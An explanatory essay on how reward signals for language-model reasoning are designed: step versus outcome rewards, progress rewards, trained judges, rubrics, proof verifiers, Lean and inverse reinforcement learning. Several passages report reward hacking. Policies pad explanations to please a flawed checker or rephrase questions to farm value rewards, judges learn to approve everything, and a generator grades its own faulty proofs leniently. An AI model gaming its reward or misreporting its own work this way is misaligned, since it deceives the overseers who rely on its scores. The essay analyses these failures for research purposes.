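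The fitted step rewards can still be wrong. If every trace gets 0.3 too much for its first step and 0.3 too little for its second, the totals and the ranking of policies are correct, but the individual step rewards do not show which steps are sound.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) later worked out more exactly how much extra data is needed to learn from total rewards instead of step rewards. For a problem with $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, learning from totals takes on the order of $H^4$ traces, while the known minimum for step rewards is of order $H^3$. The difference is polynomial, but on a 50-step problem it could mean 50 times as much data.

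### When the state is the whole text

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so two traces that differ in one early word never share a state after that word. In the coin-tossing example, the last state would contain all 20 choices, and $C$ would rise from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states reduces to coverage of whole traces at the token level in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

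The same is true of their main theorem, because $C$ is a maximum over all steps, including the last. The theorem remains correct, but the amount of data it requires can grow exponentially with the trace's length. If a new policy makes each of 50 steps 1.2 times as likely as the old one did, the ratio for that trace is $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. The lemma doesn't help either, because only one history leads to each state, so no other history can reveal a cancellation.

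Step rewards don't automatically avoid the problem, because their standard guarantees contain the same coefficient. The theorem therefore still shows that total rewards are not much worse than step rewards in the worst case, but it no longer guarantees that either is practical.

Some of the guarantee might return if different texts could count as the same state. "12 pens are 4 packs" and "four packs make 12 pens" leave the solver in the same position, and if rewards and policy depend only on the position, coverage of positions is enough. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, tested a version of this by giving a model the current state of a puzzle instead of its history of moves. After reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 76.1% of Sokoban puzzles from the current state and 2.5% from the history.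 On Sudoku the gain was much smaller, from 92.3% to 97.1%. These experiments did not compare totals with step rewards, but they suggest that merging histories can matter a great deal. A puzzle's current state is obvious, but the equivalent that Yuan and Xie propose for a proof, the set of established results, is much harder to extract from free text.

The difficulty remains when developers collect new traces during training, as they usually do with an answer checker. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove a similar near-equivalence for that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, but their result depends on a related coefficient that can also become exponential when the state is the whole text.

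### Where step labels provably win

The theorem also assumes that the total is a sum. An answer checker fits this assumption trivially. Every step earns 0 until the answer earns 1 or 0, so step rewards and totals contain the same information. But requiring every step to be valid behaves like a product. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) points out that a 100-step process with 99% accuracy per step gets 99 steps right on average, but all 100 right only 37% of the time.

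Ren and Xie prove that learning such all-or-nothing goals from outcomes can take exponentially many traces, even when $C$ is at most 2. Their example works like a combination lock that opens only if every digit is right. With 20 binary digits, a learner needs at least about 260,000 random attempts to be sure of doing reasonably well. If someone marked each digit right or wrong, a single attempt would reveal the code, since a wrong binary digit must be the other value.

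This advantage depends on how annotators mark the attempts. If they stop at the first error, as they did for PRM800K, only about one random attempt in 500,000 gets far enough to reveal anything about the last digit. First-error marks are much more useful when the policy can learn from each round before trying again, because it would then need at most 20 rounds to learn all the digits.

Real policies start with some knowledge, and *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows how strongly this affects the number of rewards needed for training. It analyzes a simplified language model in which training changes only the final layer and each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the starting model already produces that response with probability $\alpha$, the number of outcome rewards needed grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, which is manageable when $\alpha$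 is one in a thousand. On prompts where the model does no better than guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. A process reward that indicates after each token whether the response is still correct reduces this to linear growth. This result requires accurate step rewards, and the assumption of a single correct response exaggerates the difficulty for mathematics, where a problem can have many correct solutions.

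Learning from outcomes alone can be hard even when traces are short. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem whose rewards depend on $d$ hidden parameters through a nonlinear formula. A learner needs on the order of $d^2$ attempts to solve it with step rewards, but a number exponential in $d$ with only outcome rewards.

Emadi's own theorem assumes that each later step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier ones, so that the signal shrinks by a constant factor per step. At a factor of 0.85, only 0.15% is left after 40 steps. Sampling more traces from the same starting point helps little if their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of traces provides at most as much information as ten independent ones. But if later steps erase the effects of an early mistake, that mistake also does little harm to the final answer. The limit therefore matters more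 for identifying valid steps than for getting right answers.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the case for outcome rewards by showing that a judge trained only to predict final results can be forced to learn about steps. If the validity of the steps largely determines the outcome, a judge that predicts outcomes accurately must produce written reasoning that contains information about the steps. This would help explain why DeepMind's outcome model agreed so well with human step labels on GSM8K. The argument is weaker when steps and outcomes are loosely connected, as in trace B of the pen problem, where a false step still leads to £6.

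Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step supervision comes from shortcomings of the training algorithms, but that advantage can still be large. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 33.1% to 63.7% with process rewards and to 53.8% with outcome rewards. Mixing the two gave uneven results, and a reward that was 10% process and 90% outcome reached only 49.3%, worse than outcome rewards alone. One small model on an old benchmark isn't enough to settle the question, but such gaps are consistent with the theorem, which holds only up to polynomial factors that matter when the training budget is limited.

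### Why advantage works as a step reward and value may not

A developer who wants step rewards must choose what they measure. Adding up values can favour the worse of two solutions, although value seems a natural choice because continuation labels already estimate it.

Suppose there are two routes. Route a leads to a state where the best move gives a reward of 1, but the reference policy used to measure value picks a move that gives 0. Route b always gives a reward of 0.6, and the reference policy takes it.

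| | Value after step 1 | Value after step 2 | Sum of values | Sum of advantages | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route a, then the best move | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 | 1 |
| Route b | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.6 |

The start has a value of 0.6, because the reference policy would take route b. Choosing route a lowers the value to 0, an advantage of −0.6, and the best move then raises it to 1. Summing the values ranks b above a, even though a earns more reward, while summing the advantages puts a ahead by 0.4, the actual difference in reward. Jia and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a policy that maximises summed values can miss a third of the achievable reward.

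Advantages get this right because of the performance difference lemma, a result from 2002. For any policy $\pi$ and any reference policy $\mu$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected reward and the traces come from $\pi$. For text, the reason is simple. Each advantage is the value after a step minus the value before it, so all the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus the starting value. That starting value doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the policy with the highest summed advantage is also the one with the highest reward.

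Values don't cancel when they are added, so a promising position adds its value to the total reward again at every step. A trace could reach a position worth 0.9, restate the question ten times and collect another 9 points without getting any closer to the answer. When Setlur and colleagues used values from a strong policy as rewards, the trained policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

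The lemma requires exact advantages. When they are estimated, Jia and colleagues' guarantee again includes a coverage coefficient, now for every policy that training might produce. The policy may therefore still learn to produce traces on which the estimates are too high.

### Measuring progress under a separate policy

The lemma raises a difficulty for anyone hoping to speed up training: whichever reference policy is used, the summed advantages of a trace contain nothing that the outcome doesn't. Setlur and colleagues get around this by crediting each step with its own advantage only, without those of later steps. Their reference policy is a separate model called the prover, and training reinforces a step according to

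$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value after the step under the policy in training, $A^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the step's advantage under the prover and $\alpha$ is a weight.

If the policy were its own prover, the second term would repeat the first, and the update would point in the same direction as training on outcomes. A prover that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds does not help either, because its advantages are close to zero for every step.

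Best-of-K versions of the policy show where the useful range lies. With a perfect scorer, their chance of success is $1-(1-Q^{\pi})^K$, as in best-of-N sampling. Take two possible steps from which the policy itself succeeds 5% and 15% of the time:

| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Best of 4 | 19% | 48% | 29 points |
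| Best of 32 | 81% | 99% | 19 points |
| Best of 100 | 99% | 100% | 1 point |

The prover must separate the steps and also roughly agree with the policy about which are better. Suppose that the reference policy from the two-route example is the prover and $\alpha=1$. Even if the policy in training always makes the best move after route a, the first step of a scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while the first step of b scores 0.6 + 0 = 0.6. Training then pushes the policy towards b, the worse route. In Setlur and colleagues' theorem, the guaranteed improvement grows as the prover's advantages vary more across the policy's steps, and shrinks as they conflict more with the policy's own advantages. The theorem assumes exact values and a separate adjustable probability for every step in every state, so it can help in choosing a prover but does not predict the size of the gain. It also implies that a prover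 weaker than the policy can help.

Setlur and colleagues tested this on MATH with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the absolute scores are dated. They used sampled continuations to train "process advantage verifiers" to predict the prover's advantages. They then used these verifiers in beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial solutions after each step. Scoring by both value and progress retains some partial solutions that are improving from a poor start and that value alone would discard.

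Beam search with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. The paper's estimates of the reduction in computation range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. Because this comparison changes both the search method and the score, a comparison with beam search guided by value alone is more informative. The new scores were still 8 times as efficient in that comparison. For the smallest model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the larger model itself.

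In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by over 7% compared with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. Generating the continuations needed to train the verifier takes additional compute. The best prover for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which both policies soon surpassed.

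The policies trained with progress rewards also found a correct answer more often when allowed up to 128 attempts. With 64 or more attempts, the smaller policy trained on outcomes alone did worse than an earlier version that had only supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because its solutions had become too similar. Progress rewards encourage more variety because they can reinforce useful steps even in a failed trace, such as the first three lines of trace C.

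*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that process scores work better as relative signals than as absolute targets. Ordinary process reward models can give high scores to fluent solutions with wrong answers. The paper's method, PROGRS, removes this bias by recentring the scores of wrong solutions before adding them to the outcome reward. It improved accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks, but it needs an answer checker to identify the wrong solutions.

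## Judges that explain their verdicts, rubrics and proof checking

A process reward model reads a step and outputs a number. If it scores the third step of trace B 0.9, a developer can't tell whether the model missed the false reason or gave credit for the right figure. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. For the same step, it might write that 25% of £8 is £2, that the price of a pack has nothing to do with the discount, and that the step is therefore wrong.

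A score-only model gives the same number every time it reads the same text. A generative judge samples an analysis $z$ and then a verdict, so its score for a trace $y$ on a problem $x$ is an average over the analyses it might write:

$$r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(\text{correct}\mid x,y,z)\big]\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{correct}\mid x,y,z_k).$$

Developers can improve the judge's estimate by sampling more analyses or asking it to check its work again, but the gain can be modest. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took eight votes per step, which raised their best judge's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, from 61.9 to 64.1. The judge probably repeats the same mistakes across samples, since independent mistakes would cancel even in a two-way vote. The researchers suspect instead that a choice between two verdicts leaves little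 for voting to improve.

### Training a judge

Prompting an ordinary reasoning model to act as a judge works badly. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found that such models often solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Changing a few words of the instructions could change the F1 score by 3 to 4 points.

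Their remedy, ThinkPRM, is trained by imitation. They had an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write analyses of solutions from PRM800K, and kept only those that were reasonably short and whose verdict on every step matched the human label. They stopped at 1,000 analyses, which cover about 8,000 step labels, and fine-tuned several models on them. On ProcessBench, these judges scored up to 8 points higher than score-only models trained on about 100 times as many labels.

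The score-only model learned to recognise errors from the human labels, whereas for ThinkPRM the labels were used only to select good examples of a skill that the underlying models largely had already. When Khalifa and colleagues instead kept every analysis whose last verdict agreed with the answer key, they got twice as many examples but a substantially worse judge. An analysis that approves all four lines of trace B would pass that filter.

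ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it also chose better solutions than the score-only model in physics (by 8%) and programming (by 4.5%). The physics test had 86 problems and the programming test had 200, so these leads amount to roughly seven and nine problems. Once ThinkPRM has marked one step as incorrect, it is biased towards marking later ones incorrect too.

Xiong and colleagues, at Meta, used reinforcement learning instead. They first taught the policy to divide its working into chunks that each serve one purpose, because splitting at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it. They then sampled 16 continuations after each chunk and labelled the chunk good or bad. In the best versions, the label took into account how the chunk changed the success rate. Finally, they used GRPO to train the judge, which wrote four analyses of each chunk and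 earned a reward of 1 for each verdict that matched the label. For the 7-billion-parameter model, labelling took 14 days on eight GPUs and training took another five days.

Their ablations separate the effect of writing an analysis from the effect of reinforcement learning. All four judges below start from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and use the same kind of label.

| Judge | ProcessBench score |
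|---|---|
| Score only, supervised training | 35.7 |
| Verdict without analysis, reinforcement learning | 47.9 |
| Analysis and verdict, reinforcement learning | 60.5 |
| The same, without balancing good and bad labels | 47.9 |

Reinforcement learning and the written analysis each added about 12 points. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the analysis added only 2, presumably because a weak model's analyses don't help it much. Balancing good and bad chunks mattered because a judge trained on more good chunks than bad ones can get a high reward by approving nearly everything. With the best kind of label, based on the progress measure of Setlur and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 and its score-only counterpart 39.7.

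These are still continuation labels, so training would reward the judge for approving the false step in trace B. Better labels may help more than explanations. The Qwen team's score-only model, trained on filtered labels, reached 73.5 on the same benchmark, although it used a different starting model and different data.

The two studies had different results with imitation. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, a small judge trained on a fixed set of filtered analyses scored 23.1, slightly below the score-only model's 24.1. Differences in the starting models and labels may explain the conflicting results. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already reason at length, using a strong reasoning model's analyses, which they had checked against human labels. Xiong and colleagues started from an ordinary instruction-following model and had only continuation labels for filtering the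 analyses.

### Rubrics as rewards

A judge of mathematics can ask whether a step is right. Medical advice can be accurate, incomplete and badly explained all at once, so the judge needs to know what to look for. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, each with a weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, a language model reads a reference answer and writes the criteria, on average seven or eight per question. A judge then marks each criterion $c_j$ as met (1) or unmet (0), and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

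$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a named pitfall. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3.

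Suppose one response applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends the full 780 units without a warning. It meets the criteria for the formula and for using the patient's data, and scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. Another gives the safe dose with no explanation. It meets the dose criterion, avoids the pitfall and scores 1.9/5.3, or 0.36. The rewards are nearly equal, although the first response could harm the patient, because a weighted sum lets points from other criteria offset a dangerous mistake.

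Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the fixed weights. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
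| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement comes from showing the judge a reference answer, and turning that answer into a rubric adds about four points. HealthBench also favours this method because it scores responses with rubrics. On a more independent test, made up of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the rubric-trained model beat the one trained on the judge's overall score by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

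Training on a rubric assumes that the rubric is complete, because the policy isn't rewarded or penalised for anything the rubric leaves out. Using the same generic rubric for every question did worse than writing one for each question, and using only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%. The importance labels seem to matter less, since removing them raised the score slightly, to 38.8%.

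In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request, a task in which a program can determine exactly which facts decided the outcome. One flawed checker rewarded the model for citing those facts but did not penalize irrelevant ones, much like a rubric without pitfalls. The model learned to pad its explanations, and the flawed checker's score reached 0.974 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

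Using a language model as the checker did no harm in this experiment, but the model only had to identify which facts an explanation cited, a much easier task than grading an argument.

Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some developers write criteria for mathematics that penalise spurious steps an answer checker would miss. For the pen problem, a criterion such as "calculates the discount from the total price" would distinguish trace A from trace B.

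### Checking steps by rule

In some fields, reasoning steps follow a published procedure, and a program can check them. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) applies this approach to assessing bias in clinical trials. Reviewers answer a fixed series of questions about a trial, such as how it assigned patients to treatments, and a decision tree turns the answers into a low, moderate or high risk of bias. The policy receives a reward at each step for addressing the right question and for answering it correctly, plus a reward for the right final rating.

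Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and tested it on trials from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence.

| Reward | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final rating only | 81.5% | 70.2 |
| Final rating and a judging model's step scores | 78.2% | 56.1 |
| Final rating and rule-checked steps | 87.9% | 76.7 |
| Rule-checked steps only | 40.2% | 35.3 |

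Adding a judge's opinion of the steps to the reward made the model worse than rewarding the final rating alone, while adding rule-based checks of the steps made it better. The gains from rule-checking were smaller on two other test sets, at 2 and 4 points of accuracy. The checks also depend on a larger language model, which wrote the stored answers that the program compares each answer with. The rules guarantee that the final rating follows from the answers, but the answers may still describe the trial incorrectly.

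The approach requires steps that a program can read, so *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) first fine-tunes the model on artificial traces in a fixed format. A program then extracts each claim and compares it with known facts. The weight of each kind of claim changes with the model's current performance on it.

### Grading proofs

An answer checker can't tell whether a proof is valid, because the problem already states the conclusion and any trace can end with it. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training but later trained a model to grade them, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes.

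Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and one with a fatal error got 0. DeepSeek then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and give a score $s'$. If the mathematicians' score was $s$, the verifier earned

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

This reward gives full marks to a verifier that correctly scores a bad proof 0, even if the faults it lists don't exist. To fix this, Shao and colleagues added a second judge, the meta-verifier, trained on experts' grades of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by its grade. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so part of the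 rise may only show that the verifier had learned to get high grades from it.

The verifier's scores then served as the reward for a proof generator, which also has to grade its own work. It writes a proof and an assessment of that proof in the verifier's format, and earns

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the generator's self-assessment. The rewards below assume that $R_{\text{meta}}$ is perfect.

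| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for reporting a fault in its proof than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it. Its best strategy is therefore to look for faults and fix them before submitting the proof.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for experts to find, so DeepSeek automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every reported fault. If the vote upholds enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it upholds no reported fault, the proof gets a score of 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and spot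 checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

For competition problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It then revises the best proofs to address the reported faults, stopping when one proof passes all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. If one analysis has a 10% chance of noticing a subtle fault, 64 independent analyses will almost certainly find it, but repeating the analysis doesn't help if the model can't recognise the fault at all.

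Experts graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof, which is good evidence that the self-grading works at this level. DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek graded the proofs with its own verifier and had trained its generator to score well with that verifier.

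### When judge and policy share their mistakes

A language model that checks another must notice errors it might make itself. Before DeepSeek added the reward for honest self-grading, its generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults in them. The generator seems to have been more lenient with its own work. Lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek builds each generator from the verifier's weights.

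Some developers have nevertheless made the policy its own judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the model scored whole solutions and trained on its own preferences for three rounds, its average on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. When it compared pairs of candidate steps instead, the average rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. Two of the benchmarks are competitions with so few problems that a single one changes the score by about 3 points. On the other four, the average rose by 0.2 points with whole-solution scoring and 1.3 with step comparison, so the decline is doubtful and the improvement is modest. The step comparisons also relied on other models, because the Qwen model had first learned to judge from examples on which OpenAI's o1 and a reward model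 trained on PRM800K agreed.

When a policy and its judge share mistakes, training can make the judge worse at detecting the policy's errors. Suppose that 20% of a policy's solutions are wrong, half because of arithmetic slips that the judge always catches and half because of a misreading that the judge shares. The judge initially catches half of the errors. Training removes the slips, because they lower the reward, but leaves the misreadings. The judge then catches none of the remaining errors, so the policy gets full reward even though 10% of its solutions are still wrong. Yang and colleagues warn of a larger version of this pattern, in which policies and evaluators adapt to each other while performance by any independent measure stagnates or declines.

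A judge can still help a policy built from the same base model. Xiong and colleagues usually built both from the same Qwen model, and letting the judge reject bad chunks of reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 73.3% to as much as 79.0%. Their judge had learned from continuations marked against an answer key, which supplied information that neither model had. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses no answer key and labels steps by combining many verification attempts by a language model, so it can't correct a misreading that most of the attempts share.

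### Formal proof

A formal proof checker shares no blind spots with the policy because it is not a language model. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, both the theorem and the proof are code. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, Lean reduces the proof to a form that a small program, the kernel, checks against the stated theorem. The resulting reward is 1 or 0, regardless of who or what wrote the proof, and a confident style can't raise it. But the policy has to write every inference in code, and a proof with one missing step earns the same 0 as nonsense unless the developer splits the proof into smaller theorems.

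The systems that proved research-level theorems in 2026 reason in ordinary language and use Lean at the end. Ordinary language lets a model explore and revise half-finished ideas, and checking the result in Lean removes the need to trust the model's own judgement of it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an internal model first found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", which settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. That proof has also passed Lean.

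When a proof has no Lean version, experts have to check it. A general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, which covers attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness in such specialised areas is hard to establish without expert review.

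A Lean certificate doesn't make a proof easy to understand. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof of a stronger version of a theorem he had proved in 2016. He presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it.

Lean also doesn't check whether the theorem means what its author intended. It would accept a proof that 12 ÷ 3 × 2 − 2 = 6, the calculation in trace B, because the equation is true, even though it leaves out the 25% discount. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, makes the same point about software. A formal check confirms only that a program meets its written specification, which may itself be wrong. A person still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, although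 that is usually far less work than checking the proof. The commenter adds that proofs that are easy to produce help here too, because an author can revise a statement and try again.

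## Inverse reinforcement learning: what a demonstration reveals about the reward

An expert's solution to a problem gives some information about what good work is, even without a mark, a preference or a list of faults, because the expert could have written something else. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the task of recovering that information by finding a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for a policy.

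Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive when nobody can write the reward down. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that even a robot that puts a peg in a hole using camera images needs a complicated reward function. A reward function for well-argued proofs would be much harder to write.

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, give the classical objective as

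$$\max_r \min_\pi \; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $J(\pi,r)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. The learner looks for a reward under which even the expert's best competitor does no better. The difference can't rise above zero, because the competitor can always copy the expert. Unfortunately, a great many rewards reach zero.

### Many rewards fit the same solution

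If every trace earns the same reward, no trace beats the expert's, so a constant reward explains any demonstration. (The constant has to apply to the whole trace. A constant for each step would favour long solutions.)

A more troublesome ambiguity affects informative rewards too. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding the change in any function of the state leaves the best policy as it was:

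$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next step and $s'$ is the text with that step added. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the text that is zero for finished traces. If later rewards count in full, the discount $\gamma$ is 1 and the added terms along a trace cancel to $-\Phi(\text{start})$. This changes the total reward of every solution to the problem by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

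We can use the answer checker's reward for the pen problem, which is 0 until the last step, and define $\Phi$ as the value of the unfinished text from the invented table.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A, answer reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace A, shaped | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Trace B, shaped | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
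| Trace C, shaped | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.95 | −0.60 |

The shaped rewards are the advantages, so demonstrations can't show whether an expert cares about progress at each step or only about the answer. Other potentials fit the demonstrations just as well. For example, if $\Phi$ is −5 after the false third step of trace B, that step earns −5.8, the last step earns +6 and the total is still 0.40. Because the state is the whole text, any scores for the earlier steps fit, provided the last step makes up the difference. When a developer reads step scores off an inferred reward, the reward model's design therefore determines which of these scores they get.

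An expert who never errs leaves the reward even less certain. If the expert always writes trace A, the rewards for A, B and C could be 1, 0 and 0, or 1, 0.99 and −50. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that such demonstrations put almost no limit on the reward in states the expert never visits, except that going there must not look better than the expert's own choice. A policy in training spends much of its time in such states. It must learn what to do after a subtraction error, for example, which a flawless expert never demonstrates.

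Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the expert from worse policies. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of valid steps. A policy that matches the expert's average on every feature then earns the same average reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. But many policies can match those averages, and neither approach identifies which one an imperfect expert is following.

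### An expert who is usually right

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for imperfection by assuming that the expert produces better solutions more often and is otherwise as random as possible. Solutions with equal rewards are then equally likely. For language models, the usual version starts from a reference model:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

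$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger $\beta$ means a more careless expert. The same formula describes a policy after perfect training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P),$$

and the right-hand side is largest when $\pi$ equals $P$.

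Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write A, B or C, and the expert values only sound solutions.

| Rewards for A, B, C | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The last two experts write the same things, although one cares four times as much as the other and is correspondingly less careful. We can't tell them apart from any number of demonstrations, since only the ratio $r/\beta$ affects behaviour. The scale of the reward doesn't matter for ranking solutions, but it matters when a developer adds the inferred reward to another reward, such as an answer checker's.

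Rearranging the formula gives the reward directly:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

With unlimited demonstrations, this expert reveals the reward of every whole trace, up to the scale and a constant for each problem. The expert's occasional mistakes provide the extra information, as an annotator's do in the Bradley–Terry model. Because the constant is unknown, scores for solutions to different problems aren't comparable. The rewards of single steps are also unknown, since shaping doesn't change the expert's behaviour here either.

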